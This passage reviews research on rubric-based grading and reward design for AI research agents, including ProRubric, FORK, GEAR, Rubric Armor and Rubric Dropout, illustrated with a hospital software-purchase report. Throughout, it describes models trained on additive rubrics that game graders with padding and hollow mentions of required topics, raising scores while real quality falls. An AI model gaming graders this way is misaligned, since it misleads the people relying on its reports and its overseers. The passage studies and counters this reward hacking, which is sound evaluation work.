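Sharma and colleagues also tested two ways to make a criterion clearer. Adding a few short examples in brackets, such as a relevant study or policy, raised agreement with people by 1 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the agent and the number of levels. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifications and further examples lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. With two levels, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, not far above what guessing would give if passes and failures were equally common.

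Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansions changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. If the people had judged the reports against only the original criteria, they and the grader would have been applying different standards, and some of the expanded criteria might have been stricter without being worse. Either way, the hospital risks getting a criterion that nobody intended if it asks a model to "make this criterion more detailed."

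Automatic revision seems safer when someone checks each change. Fan and Yoon accepted a revised criterion only if it brought the grader's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on held-out answers and a separate review found that it kept the original requirement. Their HealthBench criteria grew by an average of only 5.5 words, from 40.8 to 46.3.

The small gain from examples may not apply fully to analysis. Lists of names help a grader recognise what a criterion is about, but could also lead it to look for names. If the criterion on risks ended with "for example, unrecorded shift swaps", a grader might pass any report that contained the phrase. An example of what fails would be more useful here, such as a list of risks without a threshold. Aich and colleagues recommend both passing and failing examples to anchor subjective terms, but don't measure the effect of either.

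### Finding weak criteria before use

Rubric writers can test a rubric before using it to grade any agent. Aich and colleagues developed RIFT, a list of nine rubric faults, from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written for research agents. The fault closest to a presence check is *hackability*, which means that a writer could easily get full marks for a poor answer by adding length, sections, citations or keywords. The recommended check is to ask whether a writer could do this.

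They also tried to detect faults automatically. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for office and computing tasks and damaged half of the criteria in each, in one of eight known ways. A statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the kind of damage 75.0 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault directly, was right 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

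The classifier's measurements compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which the hospital won't have. The classifier might also overlook the most ordinary presence checks. One of its best signals for hackability came from five experts simulated by GPT-5.5, who voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. Criteria that rewarded a keyword or a heading lost most of their votes. But the experts were judging whether a subject belonged in the rubric, not whether a mention of it would pass, so "The report discusses the risks of the purchase" would probably get all five votes, since risks are essential to the decision.

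The same simulated panel suggested that weights are often wrong. In 10 of the 48 expert rubrics that could be tested, the panel tended to consider the more heavily weighted criteria less essential. Real experts might not agree with the panel. Even specialists in rubrics let presence checks through. One of the guide's examples of a sound rubric, meant to show a rubric without duplicates, gives 2 of its 7 points for "Includes limitations of the evidence".

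A more direct check is to take an answer that deserves to pass, remove the part that earns the credit and grade it again. Fan and Yoon did this with 1,000 medical answers, using GPT-5.5 to delete the required content and keep the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0 per cent of the criteria it had passed before, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8 per cent, so what remained was enough to pass most of them. When the edit removed generic statements instead, the two graders kept 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of their passes. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, and the test can't show whether the criterion or the grader was at fault. In *RubricAtlas*, by contrast, deleting the relevant passages from agents' reports cut scores by about two-thirds.

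*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the test of whether a rubric can be hacked. One model writes a poor answer designed to satisfy every criterion. A grader confirms that it gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that its flaw is serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the poor answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the changes. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

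Three rounds on the hospital's rubric might go like this:

| Round | Criterion | Hollow sentence that passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report discusses the cost of unrecorded swaps. | "Unrecorded swaps could prove costly." |
| 2 | The report gives the number of swaps at which the purchase stops saving money. | "The purchase breaks even at 500 swaps." |
| 3 | The report calculates that number from the saving, the price of an agency nurse and the share of swaps that leave a gap. | None, because any sentence that passes contains the calculation. |

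On nine sets of paired answers to general tasks, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible flaws without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having a bad answer to test, and a hospital manager may learn more by testing a rubric on one hollow paragraph than by rereading it for faults. On one group of tasks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement evidently came more from better criteria than from extra ones. However, none of the tasks was a research report, and hollow sentences are easier to miss in a longer text.

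Repeated attacks could also make a criterion rigid. The version in round 3 would fail an agent that soundly estimated the cost of swaps from the months when wards ran short of staff. Yang and colleagues require the poor answer to fail and a reviewer to approve, but don't require a set of good answers to keep passing. Zhang and colleagues spot-checked their human rubrics on answers of varying quality that the authors hadn't seen. The hospital could do the same with a few sound passages that reach different conclusions, including one that advises against the software, and undo any revision that makes them fail.

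## How can scoring rules stop mentions from adding up to a pass?

A well-written criterion controls only its own points. Recent benchmarks for research agents, such as *LifeSearch*, still use additive scoring, so an agent that fails the criterion on the break-even number can make up much of the loss by mentioning other required elements.

Researchers have proposed several other rules. Almost all the evidence on them comes from short answers, mostly to medical questions. Only *Dr.Credit* tested its rule on reports by research agents.

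### Credit for whole groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric, which uses *conjunctive grouping*: a group of criteria earns its points only if the answer meets all of them. Before training starts, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups. The score is then

score = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + WₖGₖ) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here W is the total weight of the criteria in a group, and G is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. A criterion that penalizes a fault holds when the answer avoids that fault.

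This changes what a single criterion is worth. If criteria pass or fail independently, the gain from making sure of one that would otherwise fail is

gain = group's share of the total weight × probability that all the other criteria in the group hold

Suppose one group of requirements is worth 50 of the 100 points in the hospital's rubric, and a report earns them only if it names the unrecorded swaps, counts them from the ward records and calculates the break-even point. If an agent has a 0.2 chance of giving the count and a 0.1 chance of doing the calculation, naming the swaps raises its expected score by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 point. If both chances are 0.9, naming the swaps adds about 40 points. Under additive scoring, naming them would add the same amount in both cases.

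ProRubric also gives each group a *failure clause*, a sentence describing something that loses an answer all of the group's points, whatever else the answer contains. It combines the 32 criteria for the patient with pain after a car accident into four groups, worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. The first group covers emergency care, and an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent loses all 59 points.

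In the same example, the group scores still add up, so an answer that never sends the patient to urgent care can score 75 per cent by meeting the other three groups. Grouping can also be too strict. The emergency group fails if the answer leaves out advice about not eating or drinking, so an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital can lose the same 59 points as one that doesn't.

The table shows the results of training the same small model (Qwen3-4B) under different rules. The last column comes from the editing experiment described earlier.

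| Scoring rule | Physicians' criteria | Coverage | Effect of naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | – |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | +7.3 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | −0.3 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | +1.4 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | +2.2 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | not tested |
| ProRubric with four levels per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | +1.8 |
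| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | not tested |

Every alternative beat additive scoring on both measures, but all scored far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost with additive scoring. The differences among the alternatives are small compared with the variation between training runs, and they depend on which model evaluates the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, also wrote ProRubric's groups. When GPT-5.6-luna evaluated the answers, simple grouping scored 22.4, the whole-list method 21.6, ProRubric 20.3 and additive scoring 14.4.

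Naming an item no longer raised scores clearly more than rewording the answer, which changed every score by about a point. This is encouraging, but the edits may understate the danger. Deleting an answer's key advice lowered its score by only 0.8 points under simple grouping and 2.2 under ProRubric, probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups and had little credit to lose. For the same reason, one extra name would rarely complete a group. Later in training, when a model's answers are often one criterion short, adding a name might raise the score much more.

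Longer answers also still scored higher. The model trained with ProRubric wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, up from 3,000 before training. Two judge models compared its medical answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric, and disagreed about which were better. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answers in 33 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 80 per cent.

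### What grouping can't repair

Grouping criteria makes scoring stricter only to the extent that the individual criteria are already strict. Suppose a group has five criteria, and a mention satisfies each with probability 0.9, as in the earlier example with ten criteria. If the verdicts are independent, a writer who mentions all five elements passes the group about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). But a grader that is lenient about one criterion may well be lenient about the rest, which would push the figure towards 90 per cent.

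Splitting the ten criteria into two such groups, each worth five points, lowers the expected score for naming everything from 9.00 to 5.90. Analysing three elements in the same group then adds 0.86 points, compared with 0.24 under additive scoring. Grouping therefore rewards analysis more, but a writer can still expect to earn more than half the points without analysing anything. If the criteria were so demanding that a mention passed only one time in ten, naming all five elements in a group would earn its points once in 100,000 attempts.

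The 18-word sentence about paper trading passed five checks without showing whether the swaps mattered, so it would also pass a group made from those checks. A failure clause could stop it by denying credit to any report that doesn't show how many swaps would cancel the saving, but that clause is itself just a well-written criterion.

The grader's leniency is also a problem. In ProRubric, the grader reads a description of the whole group and returns one yes or no, rather than separate verdicts that are multiplied together. Graders most often give wrong credit on compound criteria, and a group is a very large one. The hospital could avoid this by having the grader judge each criterion separately and having a program pass the group only if every criterion passes.

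*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It turns a rubric into a fixed set of scoring rules before the grader sees any answers. The language model judges each criterion, and the rules combine the verdicts. Some of these rules prevent strength elsewhere from making up for a failure. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, this method exactly matched the reference scores more often than a weighted sum did on all four datasets of individually scored answers.

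*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the grader's verdicts fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. This made little difference to how accurately the rubrics evaluated answers. The plain weighted sum did best with one grader, and an alternative beat it by 0.27 percentage points with another. The alternatives changed the weights or added up the scores branch by branch, but none made one criterion a condition for another. The result is therefore evidence against adjusting weights, but little evidence about grouping criteria that way.

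### One score for the whole list

Whole-list scoring avoids grouping by having the grader give one score from 1 to 10. It needs no preparation and worked as well as ProRubric in medicine. With a model twice the size, it reached 47.6 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for additive scoring. In science, ProRubric did better, recovering an average of 7.5 points of the lost appropriateness, more than twice as much as whole-list scoring.

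The drawback is that nobody knows how the grader arrived at the number. A rubric may require both safety and brevity but not specify which matters more when they conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight graders on 1,345 conflicts of this kind between two answers. Without step-by-step reasoning, the graders still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model, although the rubric gave no basis for choosing one. They made no mistakes when one answer was at least as good on every criterion or when the two were equal, so they could apply the criteria but were adding a priority that the rubric lacked.

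They tended to invent a majority vote among the criteria, which brings counting back. A grader that reads the hospital's whole rubric and decides that five short mentions outweigh one missing calculation repeats the fault of additive scoring, and readers can't tell this from its score of 7 out of 10. Better reasoning helps a grader follow a stated rule but can't supply a missing one. The hospital would have to write in the rubric that no report can score above 3 without a sound break-even calculation.

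### Charging for unnecessary sentences

Grouping changes how an answer earns points, but it doesn't charge for padding. Ryu and colleagues designed a reward called FORK to do that, by combining coverage with their measure of precision. The calculation has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about a sentence each and discards headings, greetings and transitions.
2. For every criterion the answer has met, the grader lists the units that justify the verdict. The criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally, so each of four units gets 0.25.
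3. The grader adds up each unit's credit across all the criteria and sets a threshold for that answer. Units at or above the threshold count as necessary, except that the grader can also strike out later repeats of the same point.
4. Separately, the grader decides whether each unit is factually correct.
5. The reward combines precision (P), the share of units that pass both tests, with coverage, or recall (R).

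With equal emphasis on both, the reward is the harmonic mean:

F = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The harmonic mean stays low if either precision or coverage is low. The padded report in the earlier example, with full coverage but only 25 per cent precision, gets an F of 0.40, and deleting the padding raises it to 1. A more general version, (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R), gives more weight to coverage when β is above 1.

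Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions under several rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench, and the other figures come from RubricHub's medical test questions.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Win rate | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
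| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, equal emphasis | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

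FORK's main improvement was from 10.6 to 68.0 per cent on RubricHub and from 22.1 to 74.1 per cent on HealthBench, measured against the best of the coverage rewards. The ordinary coverage reward did even worse. FORK's coverage was about three points lower on RubricHub and less than one point lower on HealthBench.

The row with two general criteria shows why the reward needs a separate measure of precision. The criteria were that every part of the answer should be necessary and every claim correct. They barely affected the length when added to a long list of other criteria, because a padded answer could fail both and make up the points on the others.

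For the overall preference reward, a grader judges whether the new answer is better than the untrained model's, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. Its win rates were almost as high as FORK's, so FORK's main advantage over this simpler method is greater coverage.

FORK loses more coverage on scholarly questions. On ResearchQA, a version of FORK that slightly favoured coverage scored 58.9, compared with 64.4 for the ordinary reward and 48.3 before training. It kept about two-thirds of the ordinary reward's gain, and its win rate was 67.1 per cent instead of 16.1 per cent.

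### How a single mention escapes

A single correct mention can count as necessary under FORK, because the grader is instructed to score a unit 1.00 if it alone earns a credited point. If the hospital's criterion is "discusses the risks of the purchase", one true sentence about data security and staff resistance meets it and earns full credit. A report of ten such sentences, one for each of ten presence checks, would have perfect precision and coverage.

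Analysis can score worse than mentions. The passage on shift swaps has six sentences, and if all six justify the same verdict, each gets only 0.17. None of them would count as necessary at the threshold of 0.25 used in the sample output in the grader's instructions. A report with that passage and nine one-sentence mentions would have a precision of 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent, and its reward would drop from 1 to 0.75.

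The grader's instructions allow a threshold below 0.25 when a question calls for several steps or items, and a sentence can earn credit from more than one criterion. At a threshold of 0.15, all six sentences would count and the report would keep its full reward. But the result depends on a judgement the grader makes separately for each answer. Ryu and colleagues tested the necessity verdicts by deleting the units that seemed least necessary from 40 answers. Coverage hardly fell until 40 per cent of the units had been deleted. That test measures whether the remaining sentences still meet the criteria, so it can't detect the loss of an analysis that no criterion required.

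Scoring for precision removes the padding around mentions but not the mentions. But a generic sentence earns no credit if the criterion requires a break-even calculation.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

Some criteria make sense only if an answer has met another one first. A hospital shouldn't pay much for "recommends a trial on two wards" if the report gives no reason to doubt the purchase. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a reward called GEAR, which reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the calculation is

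adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × r)

Here p is the grader's estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion, q is the same probability for the prerequisite, after any adjustment of its own, and r is the share of credit kept if the prerequisite fails. By default, r is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the criterion applies only if the prerequisite is met. For example, a penalty for omitting caveats from medical advice doesn't apply if the answer gave no medical advice. If there are several prerequisites, the formula multiplies p by one such bracket for each.

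Suppose the break-even calculation is a strong prerequisite for the recommendation. A report clearly recommends the trial (p = 0.9) but almost certainly lacks the calculation (q = 0.1). Its credit is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If the report included the calculation, its credit would be 0.9.

Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, legal and general writing tasks and averaged their scores on three benchmarks.

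| Scoring rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict version did worse than the plain sum, which is hard to reconcile with the success of all-or-nothing groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. GEAR argues that strict rules are brittle when graders make mistakes, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. The two studies also used different models, graders and groupings. Both indicate that an answer need not lose all its credit for one failure. ProRubric did about as well with four levels of credit per group as with two.

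GEAR still gives full points for a mention when a criterion has no prerequisite. "Names the main risk" is a natural prerequisite for every other criterion on risk but has none of its own, so the rubric's author would have to give it very little weight. A person or a language model must also work out the dependencies for every rubric, and a mistaken dependency takes credit away from good work. The benchmark scores don't show whether the improvement came from better analysis.

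*Dr.Credit* instead requires evidence to be new. While an agent searches, a grader keeps a list of the support found so far for each criterion and credits each web page only for what it adds. A second article saying that shift swaps can cause problems would earn no credit, but an article showing how often a swap leaves a gap would earn some. This credit supplements the usual additive score for the finished report.

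The agent scored 50.3 on Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 46.8 for the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on the final score alone. It also scored higher on another set of research tasks, DeepResearchBench, for both depth (44.7, up from 40.9) and comprehensiveness (45.1, up from 42.1). But the agent can still collect good evidence and then write two generic sentences, because the rule for scoring the report hasn't changed.

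### Leaving criteria out at random

Developers can also make the scoring criteria less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training program ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every step, keeping at least three. It scores all the answers to one question on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. Testing uses the full rubric.

Leaving out criteria at random during training makes a shortcut that satisfies only one criterion an unreliable way to score well. Suppose one answer leads its rivals because of a single criterion worth six points, and another leads on six criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both answers lead by three points on average. But the first loses its lead in half of the training steps, while the second loses its whole lead in only one step in 64. Training therefore reinforces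 the second more steadily.

This argument isn't entirely reassuring for analysis. The six-point criterion could reward an easy trick, but it could also reward the break-even calculation, and the six small criteria could reward mentions. Dropout also leaves the average credit for each criterion unchanged relative to the others. The researchers describe the argument as intuition, not an established mechanism.

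Their results are more favourable than the argument suggests. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on science rubrics averaged 57.4 on ResearchQA late in training when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 50.4 when none were. The gains were largest on analytical criteria such as comparisons and limitations. On difficult HealthBench questions, that model gained 2.0 points and one half its size gained 3.0. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained.

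Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the list missing, the model's ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, about three-quarters of the drop with the full list.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If three criteria all reward a mention of risk and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the whole requirement half the time. This improved the results on both benchmarks at every model size.

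### Judges who never see the list

In a *rubric-free comparison*, judges choose between two answers without seeing the rubric. This can reveal that a scoring rule has gone wrong even when nobody knows how. The reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found after medical training also appears on individual questions. On 304 of the 432 questions where each panel had a majority winner, the judges with the rubric chose the trained model's answer and the judges without it chose the untrained model's. On HealthBench, the same reversal occurred on 237 of 718 questions.

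A reversal on 70 per cent of questions is a clear sign that the rubric rewards different things from what readers want. It doesn't show the cause, which could be padding, errors, empty mentions or a judge with unusual preferences.

Win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge answers using the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which favour short, accurate answers. FORK's win rate over the untrained model was 68.0 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for a variant whose precision criteria came from comparing answers before training. With a different set of instructions, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8 per cent and the variant's to 88.6 per cent. FORK beat the untrained model under both sets of instructions, but its large lead over the variant disappeared under the second.

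An audit is more convincing if it uses several judges and at least two sets of instructions, written before anyone sees the results. The instructions should also focus on the reader's actual problem, because "Which report would better help the director decide whether to sign?" is harder to satisfy with a list than "Which report is better overall?" The developer also has to keep the comparison out of training. The overall preference reward shows that training on such comparisons can work well, but a model trained to score well with one judge needs a different judge to audit it.

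### Accepting one report or training a model

The hospital is deciding whether to accept one report, and it can be much stricter than a developer. It could name a few criteria that a report must pass, such as a break-even point calculated from the ward records, and reject a report that fails any of them, whatever its total score. This would also close the gap that ProRubric leaves between groups. Strict prerequisites suit the hospital too, because a person can check the verdict each prerequisite depends on.

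Compulsory criteria also cause more good reports to fail. If a grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of sound passages and the hospital has five compulsory criteria, the hospital will reject about 23 per cent of good reports. With only one report to judge, a manager can reread the passage for each failed criterion before rejecting the report.

A developer can't be that strict, because in the kind of training used in these studies, the model learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question. When ProRubric put all the criteria in a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets. Smaller groups or partial credit preserve the differences.

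The hospital can use precision to look for padding if someone checks that the sentences marked as unnecessary aren't part of an analysis. To compare reports without a rubric, the hospital needs a second report, which it could get by giving the same records to an agent that hasn't seen the list of required elements.

Crediting new evidence during a search is mainly useful to developers, since the hospital is buying the report and not the search. Random dropout of criteria is useful only to developers. It works because a model is graded on a different part of the list at each of hundreds of training steps. A hospital has only one report to grade, so if it dropped half its criteria at random, it would have a 50% chance of not checking the break-even point.
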